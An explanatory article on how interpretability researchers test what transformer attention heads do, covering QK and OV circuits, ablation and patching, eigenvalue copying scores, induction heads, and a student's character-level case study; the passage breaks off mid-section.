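# How researchers test what an attention head does, and why quotation and bracket explanations often fail

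## What an attention head does and what a claim about it must predict

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. A large model has thousands of them. Heads acquire their functions during training, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have to work out afterwards what each head does. They usually begin by looking at which words a head draws on and naming the pattern, such as "pairs quotation marks" or "matches brackets". Such names are easy to come up with but often wrong, because a single pattern tends to fit several explanations. Telling those explanations apart requires testing the head on inputs for which they predict different results, and usually intervening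 in the model's computations as well.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or, in some small models, single characters. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

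The residual stream runs from the tokens to the logits, with one vector per position. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into its starting vector. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and a final unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the sum into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and in which a component's output stays unless another component removes it. Attention heads carry information between positions. The other main components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each position separately.

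### Where a head attends and what it writes

At each position $i$ a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by three matrices of its own, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is the attention score between them. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query vector, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head, and a softmax over positions turns them into weights that sum to one:

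$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

These weights are the attention pattern. In GPT-style models, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Bidirectional models such as BERT don't have this mask. The head then averages the value vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

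Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ settles where the head attends, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ settles what it moves. Put the embedding and unembedding at the ends and each pair becomes a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

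Each entry in the QK circuit is the attention score, before scaling, for one query token and one attended token. Each entry in the OV circuit is how much the head raises or lowers the logit of one output token when it attends fully to one source token. Some papers, including *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), treat the vectors as rows and write the same products in the opposite order, as $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$.

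For a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the logits at position $i$ are then a plain sum:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, written as a one-hot vector, and $h$ runs over the heads. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture only which tokens tend to follow that token. Everything that depends on earlier text comes through the heads. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a quotation mark, and the OV circuit's entry from quotation mark to quotation mark is 5. The head then adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the logit for another quotation mark, which multiplies the odds of that token against any other by about 55.

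Because of this split, what a head writes depends only on the token it attends to and the weight it puts there. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit receives no information about which preposition it is attending from.

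The two formulas omit token position and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each component. Rotary position encoding makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens as well as on the tokens themselves, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, calls it the dominant scheme in large language models. Beyond the first layer, a head also receives vectors that earlier components have changed, so the pair of tokens no longer determines the score. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, which makes it easy to find a few that look meaningful. Researchers use summaries such as the eigenvalues of the OV circuit partly for that reason.

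### What a claim has to cover

To say that a head "closes quotations" is to claim three things: from inside a quotation, it attends to the opening mark; its output raises the logit of the closing mark; and the model would be worse at closing quotations without it. Each can be true when the others are false. A head may attend to opening marks but write nothing that affects the model's prediction. Or it may attend and write exactly as claimed, but removing it changes nothing because another head does the same thing.

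The attention pattern can be used to test the first part of the claim, and the OV circuit the second. Testing the third requires an intervention. Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, with its average over a dataset or with its value on some other input. If the model then gets worse at the task, it was relying on the head, though this inference has pitfalls that depend on the replacement. Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another and records how the output changes. It works best with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one component's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run raises the logit for "Paris" and lowers the logit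 for "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

The choice of prompt pair limits what the test can find. A component that registers only that the sentence is in English, or that the answer will be a place, behaves identically on both prompts, so the test can't detect it. The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching a corrupted value into a clean run, which shows whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, from patching a clean value into a corrupted run, which shows whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If an output needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

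### One head, four explanations

Take a model whose tokens are whole words and punctuation marks, with the same token for opening and closing quotation marks, and with a special start token in front of every text. It reads:

`" Stop " she said . " Stop`

At the final `Stop`, a head raises the logit for a quotation mark. One explanation is quotation pairing, in which the head attends to the mark that opened the current quotation and writes the mark that closes it. Another is induction, in which the head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. A quotation mark followed the earlier `Stop`, so both explanations predict the same next token, and that token can't show which one is correct.

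The attention pattern can distinguish pairing from induction, because pairing predicts attention to the second opening mark and induction predicts attention to the mark after the first `Stop`. But the second opening mark is also the token just before the second `Stop`, so a previous-token head would attend to it whatever the text was about. Attention to that mark fits both explanations, so it isn't enough to call the head a "quotation head".

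The QK circuit would not have helped here. All three quotation marks in the text are the same token, so a table indexed by tokens gives them the same score. Any head that prefers one of them must use position or information from an earlier layer. A large QK entry for quotation marks is compatible with every proposed explanation.

Two added words pull the explanations apart:

`" Stop now " she said . " Please Stop`

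From the final `Stop`, the pairing explanation still predicts attention to the second opening quotation mark. A previous-token head would attend to `Please`, and an induction head would attend to `now`. The induction head would also predict `now` as the next token, whereas the pairing explanation predicts a quotation mark.

This still leaves one rival explanation, that the head might attend to the latest quotation mark of any sort, whether or not a quotation is open. Inside a quotation the latest mark is the opening mark, so the two explanations make different predictions only after a quotation has closed. In the second text, `said` is a suitable query for testing this (`she` is a poor choice, because the closing mark is its previous token). From `said`, a latest-mark head attends to the closing mark after `now`, while a pairing head has no open quotation to pair. Elhage and colleagues observed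 that induction heads attend to the special first token and do nothing when there is no earlier match, and a pairing head would presumably do the same. The start token also matters here because without it, the first token would itself be a quotation mark.

| Explanation | First text, final `Stop` | Second text, final `Stop` | Second text, `said` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation pairing | second opening mark; predicts a quotation mark | second opening mark; predicts a quotation mark | start token; writes almost nothing |
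| Latest quotation mark | second opening mark | second opening mark | closing mark after `now` |
| Previous-token head | second opening mark | `Please` | `she` |
| Induction | mark after the first `Stop`; predicts a quotation mark | `now`; predicts `now` | start token; writes almost nothing |

The latest-mark and previous-token rows give no next token because those explanations describe only where the head attends. A previous-token head may have no direct effect on the logits and only pass information to a later head, as in the usual induction circuit.

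Interventions, like attention patterns, can fail to distinguish between explanations. If ablating the head on the first text lowered the logit for the quotation mark, that would show that the model depends on the head, but it would fit pairing and induction equally well. On the second text, the same ablation should lower the logit for the quotation mark if pairing is right and for `now` if induction is right. Researchers can test this more sharply by making a second version of that text with only `now` changed to `here`, then copying the head's output at the final `Stop` from the `here` version into the `now` version. This should shift the prediction from `now` towards `here` if induction is right, but do very little if pairing is right, because the quotation is just as open in both versions.

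Real heads spread their attention and have exceptions, so a serious test uses many texts of each type and compares averages.

### The dispute of 2019

Attention weights assign each word in a sentence a share of a total of one. For some years, researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption on text classifiers and question-answering models built from recurrent networks, an older architecture, with an attention layer on top. In one negative film review, the attention fell on "waste". They constructed a different set of weights that fell mostly on "was", and the model's output stayed the same to two decimal places. Across their datasets, the learned weights agreed only modestly with other measures of which words mattered.

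Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, intervened more directly. They set the highest attention weight in trained classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted label changed. On each of four datasets, at least 84% of test documents kept their label both after this change and after the removal of a randomly chosen weight. Part of this result doesn't count against attention weights as a measure of importance, because a document about sport, for example, usually indicates its topic in several sentences. But removing weights in order of gradient (how sensitive the decision is to each weight) often changed the label after fewer removals than removing them in order of size.

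Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computed them and adjusted them separately for every input, without showing that any actual model would produce those weights. When they trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention, they succeeded on some tasks, though the attention changed less than it had in Jain and Wallace's experiments. They then used the weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect). One of the four datasets, a medical one, showed no such gap. They also found tasks where making all the weights equal barely reduced performance, which makes those tasks useless for testing whether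 attention explains a model's predictions. They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which matches what the model computes.

None of these experiments involved transformer heads, which pass their output on to further heads. Elhage and colleagues later argued that, in attention-only transformers, a head acting alone is straightforward to interpret from its attention pattern and OV circuit, but the naive reading goes wrong when heads feed into one another.

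Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat the dispute as resolved. In their review, attention patterns are a good source of hypotheses, and researchers test them with causal intervention, above all head ablation. This seems right as a description of how practice changed, although they credit Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with head-ablation evidence that the 2019 paper does not contain. It is less clear whether anyone won the original argument. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the exchange neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable, and neither side has definitive theoretical support.

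The turn to interventions did not produce a standard test either. Kadem and Zheng concede that ablation mostly establishes whether a head is necessary, and that when a head does several unrelated jobs, ablation can show that it matters but not what for. Researchers now commonly combine ablation, patching and attempts to decode information from a head's output, but according to *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), the field has no agreed protocol for validating claims based on that combination.

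## Copying and induction heads in small models: the evidence from eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues summarized the eigenvalues of a head's OV circuit in a single number, so that they could tell whether the head copies without searching the whole circuit. A head copies if attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. They used the number first to sort the heads of a one-layer model and then, in a two-layer model, to test their account of how induction heads work. Neither model had MLPs. A typical layer had 12 heads, each with query, key and value vectors of length 64.

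### What the eigenvalues measure

The OV circuit is the matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, with a column for each attended token and a row for each output token. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv = \lambda v$. The vector has one entry per vocabulary token, so it can represent a group of tokens.

If an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to the group of tokens in its eigenvector raises the logits of that same group. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of the group as a set of tokens that raise one another's probability, such as plural words, or one word with and without a capital letter. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so it's more accurate to picture two opposed sets, such as singular and plural words. Attending to a member of one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other.

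When an eigenvalue is negative, attending to a group of tokens lowers that group. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, $a + bi$ and $a - bi$, and describe a rotation from one group of tokens towards another. In the simplest case, attending to token 1 raises token 2, attending to token 2 lowers token 1, and neither token affects itself. The eigenvalues are then $i$ and $-i$.

The copying score sums this up for a whole head:

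$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(\lambda_i)}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

It is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive real numbers, −1 if they are all negative, and 0 if the positive and negative parts cancel. It's also cheap to compute. The head passes everything through a vector of length 64, so $M$ has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, however large the vocabulary. Two matrices multiplied in either order have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so researchers can find them from the 64-by-64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$. (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a cruder version of the statistic, which just counts the positive real eigenvalues.)

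We can tell whether a head's score is high only by comparing it with what an untrained head would get. Elhage and colleagues compared their heads with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The eigenvalues of these matrices are spread symmetrically around zero, and many are complex, so the positive and negative parts roughly cancel. The comparison isn't exact, because an OV circuit is a product of several matrices, but the OV circuits in their randomly initialised models had much the same eigenvalue distribution.

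In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, which matched what the researchers saw when they read the largest entries in the tables. Copying is a sensible thing for a one-layer model to learn because a word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again. The QK circuits of these heads mostly attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, so the model tended to copy words only where they might fit.

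### Why a high score is not proof

Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the copying score is (1 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 1, the highest possible. But the top-left entry is −1, so when this head attends to the first token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second's by 2. When it attends to the second token, it lowers the first token's logit by 4 and raises the second's by 5. The head favours the second token whichever one it attends to, so it isn't copying in the usual sense.

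This can happen because eigenvectors don't have to be at right angles. Here they are $(2, -1)$, with eigenvalue 1, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 3, and the angle between them is only about 18 degrees. The first token on its own is the vector $(1, 0)$, which is the difference between them:

$$M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = 1\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix} - 3\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

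Both eigenvectors keep their direction, but the one being subtracted grows three times as much, so the result points the other way.

There is a more general limitation. The eigenvalues of a square matrix always add up to its trace, which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. The imaginary parts of the complex pairs cancel, so the numerator of the copying score is exactly

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(\lambda_i) = \mathrm{tr}(M) = \sum_t M_{tt}$$

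where $M_{tt}$ is the effect of attending to token $t$ on the logit of token $t$. The numerator therefore leaves out every effect of one token on a different token, including the effect of "(" on ")".

Consider a head with just those two tokens, "(" first and ")" second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & b \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attending to "(" raises ")" by 5 and "(" by only 1, as a bracket-closing head would need to do. If attending to ")" has no effect on "(" ($b = 0$), both eigenvalues are 1 and the copying score is 1. The score would still be 1 if the 5 were 0 or −5. If attending to ")" raises "(" by 5 ($b = 5$), the eigenvalues are 6 and −4 and the score drops to 0.2. The numerator, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is 2 in all of these cases. The off-diagonal entries can change the score only through the denominator, and sometimes they don't change it at all.

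Straight quotation marks are a little different, because the opening and closing marks are the same token. The effect of one mark on the next is therefore on the diagonal and counts toward the copying score, but the diagonal has one term for every token in the vocabulary. For example, one head in a small character-level model has a copying score of 0.615. This shows that, on balance, tokens raise their own logits through the head, but not that the head closes quotations.

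The score also misses some behaviour that seems to count as copying. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". These heads copy a name, but the entry is off the diagonal because " Ralph" and "alph" are different tokens. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms.

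"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports other measures of copying, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These gave similar results in the paper's models, though the paper considers no measure, including the eigenvalue score, a fully robust definition of copying. It supports the eigenvalue score by arguing that so many positive eigenvalues would be unlikely by chance, and that the score matched the tables for the heads inspected. This is a reasonable case for using the score to find candidate copying heads, at least in similar models.

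### How two heads form an induction head

Suppose a text contains "green lamp" and later "green" again. A copying head in a one-layer model can attend from the second "green" to any earlier word that might follow it, so "lamp" shares the head's attention with "door" and "grass" if they have also appeared. The head can't pick out the word that followed "green" last time, because its key at "lamp" depends only on "lamp" and its position.

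A second layer removes this restriction. In the simplest version of the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, two heads work together:

1. At "lamp", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "green" and adds a vector representing "green" to the residual stream. The stream at "lamp" now holds information about both words.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its key at "lamp" partly from the added vector. The key now represents the word before "lamp".
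3. At the second "green", the induction head computes a query that represents the current word.
4. The query matches the key at "lamp", so the head attends there.
5. The head's OV circuit copies, so it raises the logit of "lamp".

The induction head attends to the token just after an earlier occurrence of the current token, because the previous-token head has shifted the keys forward by one position.

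When an earlier head's output goes into a later head's key in this way, it is called K-composition. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for the query and the value. The first two change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ with a composition score:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

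Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the later head reads from the directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. The researchers then subtracted from the score the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

In the two-layer model, most pairs of heads showed no more composition than random matrices would. But a group of second-layer heads, the induction heads, showed strong K-composition with one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. V-composition seemed unimportant. The researchers checked this with an ablation that held all the attention patterns fixed and removed every path on which one head's output passed through another head's OV circuit. The loss hardly changed.

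### Two checks on the account and a correction

Elhage and colleagues first tested the heads' behaviour on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. In the second and third copies, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Because the tokens were random, the next one could be predicted only from the earlier copies, not from patterns in English.

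On ordinary text, a simple copying head may attend to an earlier word because that word often follows the current one, and this can look like induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses repeated random sequences to avoid this confusion. It defines an induction head as one that, on such a sequence, attends to tokens that came after earlier copies of the current token (or of recent ones) and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Real heads do this to varying degrees, so the definition needs a cut-off. The paper defines the heads by their behaviour partly because eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLPs.

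The random-token test can also give a false positive. If the repeated sequence is 50 tokens long, a head that always attends 49 positions back will produce the same pattern as an induction head. Repeating sequences of different lengths would distinguish the two, because the fixed-distance head would attend to the wrong token whenever the length wasn't 50.

The second check used the weights. If the mechanism is right, the OV circuit of an induction head should copy, and the route through its keys should match each token with itself. That route also has a token-by-token table:

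$$W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Each entry in the QK matrix is the amount added to the attention score for one pairing of the current token with the token just before the candidate position. Matching a token with itself puts large positive numbers on the diagonal, so the eigenvalues should be mostly positive. When Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive its QK and OV eigenvalues were, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were high.

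"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" raises the objection that this evidence might be circular, because the heads were chosen for their strong K-composition and the K-composition term was then used as evidence. It replies that the composition score measures how large the term is, and a large term doesn't have to have positive eigenvalues. It adds that there was no prior reason to expect all the OV circuits to have positive eigenvalues. The reply about size is sound, since multiplying a matrix by −1 reverses the sign of every eigenvalue but leaves the norm the same. A head selected by its norm could just as well have been one that avoids matching tokens. However, the check has the same weaknesses as other uses of eigenvalues to measure copying, and it covered a handful of heads in one model.

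After publication, the researchers found a mistake in the figure showing composition scores. To save time, their code reordered the matrices inside the product before computing the norm. This is harmless for traces and eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. As a result, the figure measured how much of the induction head's query was built from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. An induction head should score highly on this measure, while other kinds of composition mostly disappear, so the mistake made the model look tidier than it was.

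The correction also affects the circularity question, because the researchers had selected the heads with a quantity more closely tied to induction than they realised. That quantity doesn't depend on sign either, so the reply still holds. In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. So the five steps above are a minimal version of what some of these heads do, and later tests have raised further doubts about the standard mechanism.

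Some of the evidence from weights extends to larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared heads in several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Heads with the induction attention pattern had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers, and the difference was statistically significant throughout. These other heads are a better baseline than random matrices because they come from the same trained model and the same depth.

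*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) instead uses a number, $\rho$, that reflects how strongly a head's weights are coupled to rotary position encoding. Induction depends on matching content wherever it occurs, so induction heads should have a low $\rho$. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and a head's induction score on repeated random sequences was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all in the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by $\rho$, depending on the model. Many other heads also have a low $\rho$ but aren't strong induction heads, and the paper calls a low value necessary but not sufficient.

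### Negative eigenvalues: L1H5 and antonym heads

The copying score treats negative eigenvalues only as evidence against copying, but they can also indicate what a head does. One example is head 5 in layer 1 (L1H5, counting from zero) of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. This head attends from a word to other words in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", or from "red" to "green" and "blue", but it avoids other copies of the same word. If the text has no other word from the category, the head attends to the start token.

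Researchers replaced each earlier component with its average output and found that this pattern depends on the token embeddings and the first MLP, and hardly on word position or the first attention layer. They can therefore compute the head's attention score for any pair of tokens in the vocabulary by passing each token through the first MLP on its own and adding the result to the token's embedding.

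For a token with vector $x$, the score against itself is $x^\top W_{QK}\, x$. Only the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$, the average of the matrix and its transpose, contributes to this. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and eigenvectors $p_i$ at right angles, so for any two tokens $x$ and $y$ its contribution to the score is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, (p_i \cdot x)(p_i \cdot y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same, each product of brackets is a square, so a negative eigenvalue can only lower the score. If they differ, the product can be negative, and a negative eigenvalue then raises the score. A head can therefore use positive eigenvalues for what animals have in common and negative ones for what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The symmetric part alone reproduced the pattern in L1H5. The problem in the two-token example above can't arise here, because the eigenvectors are at right angles.

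Of the 64 eigenvalues examined, 33 were negative. About half would be negative in a random matrix too, so this count alone isn't evidence of anything. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero, or reversing their signs and halving their size, raised the scores between a token and itself, as the formula guarantees. Tokens in the same category still scored highly with one another, which the formula doesn't guarantee. This shows that the category structure doesn't depend on the negative eigenvalues.

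But this experiment recalculated the table of scores and did not run the altered model on text. It explains why L1H5 attends where it does, but does not show what the head writes or whether GPT-2 small's predictions depend on it.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) interprets eigenvalues in a similar way. Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a one-layer model with two heads, the paper interprets an eigenvalue of about −5.2 in the first head's QK circuit as a moderate suppression mechanism, and classifies the same head's OV circuit as copying. A negative eigenvalue shows that the head scores some direction negatively, but finding out which tokens this affects requires examining the eigenvector.

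Antonym heads provide an example from the OV circuit. They raise "cold" when they attend to "hot", and "false" when they attend to "true". A perfect antonym head for one pair of words would have this table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head's eigenvalues are 1, for the two words together, and −1, for the difference between them. This is what one would expect of a head that keeps the topic and reverses the meaning. But its copying score is 0, the same as for a head with no pattern.

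The search for these heads used 54 pairs of opposites. It restricted each head's OV circuit to those 108 words and counted how often the word with the highest logit was the opposite of the source word. The best head in Pythia-1b got just over 60% right, and some of its errors were near misses, such as "soft" for "loud". Visual inspection identified a head of this type in 11 of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters. The largest eigenvalues of these heads were nearly always negative, with almost no imaginary part, unlike those of a random sample of heads. An attempt to test the interpretation directly, by isolating the directions that the heads reverse, was inconclusive.

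Choosing the word list first keeps the table manageable, but a search can then find only what someone thought to look for. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which generalizes this idea into a method called MAPS, points out that a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$ has $2^{|\mathcal{V}|}$ possible subsets of rows, far too many to check.

The antonym heads were also tested by ablation. The four models with the best antonym heads received a list of opposites, one pair per line, and each head in turn had its output replaced with its average. In two of the models, removing the head with the highest score on the OV table did the most damage to predictions of the second word in each pair. In the other two, removing some other head did more damage. This supports the idea that the models use these heads, but it doesn't establish that the heads are specific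 to opposites. The model also has to infer from the earlier lines that the second word should be an opposite, and removing a head involved in that would hurt its predictions too. Running the same ablation on a list of synonyms would help to separate the two explanations.

### What weights leave out in deeper heads

Token-by-token tables are less suited to deep heads. The OV circuit gives a head's direct effect on the logits if its input is a plain embedding, but a deep head's input also includes what earlier heads and MLPs have added.

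A partial solution is to pass the embeddings through the early layers first. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* calls the result the effective OV circuit when it includes the first MLP. Researchers used this method to identify successor heads, which raise the logit of "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday". The tables for the antonym heads were usable only after the words had passed through both the first attention layer and the first MLP. Whether a head looks meaningful can therefore depend on how much of the model the embeddings pass through first, and there is no general rule for how much to include.

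Even a clear OV circuit can't show when a head will act. In GPT-2 small, head L10H7 lowers the logit of almost any token it attends to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Copy Suppression* that the head acts when earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared before in the text. Lowering that prediction corrects the model's tendency to copy too readily. From the weights alone, the head might seem only to discourage repetition, since no table of token pairs contains what the earlier layers have predicted at a given position.

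Layer normalisation causes further trouble because it rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the text. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) avoids this by converting its models to work without layer normalisation. These are masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Without the rescaling, the researchers could split an induction head's attention score exactly into contributions from earlier components. They also ablated each head, replacing its output with its average at that position over prompts with no repetition, and measured how much induction remained.

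The head may also be the wrong unit to analyze. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts, ignoring the boundaries between heads. None of the query and key parts it found was confined to one head. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that heads share computations. If they do, the eigenvalues of any one head describe only part of the computation.

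The composition score has had a challenge as well. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few strong directions can dominate it, even if two heads otherwise have little in common. Their alternative ignores strength. It takes the subspace that the earlier head writes to and the subspace that the later head reads from, and measures the overlap between them:

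$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, found by pairing the closest directions in the two subspaces, then the next closest, and so on. If the subspaces share $k$ directions and are otherwise at right angles, the Projection Kernel is $k$. In GPT-2 small it can range from 0 to 64, and it would be about 5.3 for two random subspaces.

In a two-layer attention-only model, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the top two previous-token heads with the top two induction heads. The Projection Kernel was high for both previous-token heads when paired with the stronger induction head, and low for the other pairs. Only one of those two high pairs stood out on the composition score, which was noisier in general.

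The researchers then tested the Projection Kernel and the composition score on GPT-2 small, where earlier research on indirect object identification had labelled many heads. They added some labels of their own, bringing the total to 36 of the 144 heads, and checked whether pairs with high scores tended to contain labelled heads. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would get about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads had labels, so the composition score did hardly better than chance. For pairs where the earlier head's output feeds the later head's value, two standard similarity measures beat both. The Projection Kernel also scored higher on average than the composition score in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

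These results are a reason to be careful with composition scores in larger models, but not to discard them. The labels come from a single task, and Yamagiwa and colleagues accept that the composition score might capture relationships that the task doesn't involve. The Projection Kernel also uses only subspaces, so it can't distinguish a head that matches tokens from one that avoids matching them. The eigenvalue check on induction heads relied on that distinction.

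It also does not identify what a head does. In GPT-2 small, it showed that head L4H7 had unusually strong connections to heads before and after it. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that L4H7 might be an identity head, one that attends mainly to its own position and passes the contents on, but they had to look at its attention patterns to confirm this. They could not yet say what L4H7 adds, since the residual stream carries information forward anyway.

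## One head in a character-level model: quotation marks and brackets ruled out

In 2026 Ameya Panchal, a computer science undergraduate, trained a small character-level transformer on texts by Nietzsche and tried to work out what one of its attention heads does. The model has six blocks, each with four heads and an MLP. Panchal considered three possible functions for the head: copying, pairing quotation marks and matching brackets. Copying remained consistent with the tests, but a few test sentences ruled out the other two. The study is small and its author is new to the field, but it reports the failed explanations as well as the result.

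The weights of a character-level model are unusually easy to read. English prose in a plain text file uses perhaps a hundred distinct characters, so a head's OV circuit has only around 10,000 entries, and one person can look through all of them. This makes it easier to find out what a head writes, but also easier to come across an entry that looks like grammar.

### From a copying score to a quotation mark

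Panchal began with the copying score. Head 0 in block 5 (B5H0, counting from zero) scored 0.615, and the next-highest head scored 0.35. A random matrix would score about 0, so 0.35 isn't negligible, but B5H0 scored far higher, and Panchal treated it as the only candidate.

The study's search for high copying scores could easily have missed a bracket-closing head among the other 23, because that score is a poor guide to whether a head raises ")" when it attends to "(".

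The next step was to find out what B5H0 copies. The eigenvectors seem the obvious place to look, since each one is a weighted list of characters. The trouble is that the size of an entry in the OV circuit depends partly on the lengths of the vectors involved. If $e_s$ is the embedding of the attended character $s$, and $u_t$ is the vector that the unembedding matrix uses for the output character $t$, the entry is

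$$M_{ts} = u_t^\top W_{OV}\, e_s$$

Doubling the length of $e_s$ doubles every entry for that character, even though the head's weights haven't changed. Panchal found that these lengths dominated the eigenvectors. Each eigenvector mixes all the characters, so dividing by a single number could not correct for the lengths.

A diagonal entry involves only one character, so its lengths are easy to remove:

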